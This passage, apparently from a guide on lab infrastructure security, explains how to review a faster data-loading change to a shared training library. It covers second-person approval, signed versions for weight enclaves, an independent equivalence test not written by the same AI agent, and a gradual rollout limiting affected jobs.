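A third researcher has found a faster way to load training data and wants to add it to the library that all the laboratory's training jobs use. He can test it immediately on a private copy of the library in the limited environment. Changing the shared library is a promotion, so a second person must approve it. Because the largest training jobs use the library inside weight enclaves, the version used there also needs tests and a signature.

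This change deserves a slower review than either experiment. If the new code silently skipped one training example in a thousand, every model trained with it would be slightly wrong, and the researchers might blame their own ideas. Automated tests can help. Anthropic tests new infrastructure code to check that certain rules still hold, such as a rule that two machines can't exchange traffic. A similar test could give the old and new loading code the same data and require identical output.

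Someone other than the code's author should write that test. If an AI agent writes both the code and the test, the same mistake may appear in both. Carlucci and colleagues describe how one agent's error could spread. Agents read the shared code before writing more of it, so the error can become the pattern that later code and tests follow.

The laboratory can also introduce the change gradually. Suppose 200 training jobs use the library each day. If 5% of them use the new version for the first three days, a fault found in that time affects at most 30 jobs. If all of them switch at once and the fault stays hidden for ten days, engineers have 2,000 jobs to check.

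Approved code can still contain faults here, and they would affect more people than in the other two examples, because colleagues trust the library and have no reason to read it again. Some faults appear only after weeks of training a large model, so a small trial would not reveal them. The laboratory accepts that the first sign may be an expensive model that performs worse than expected.
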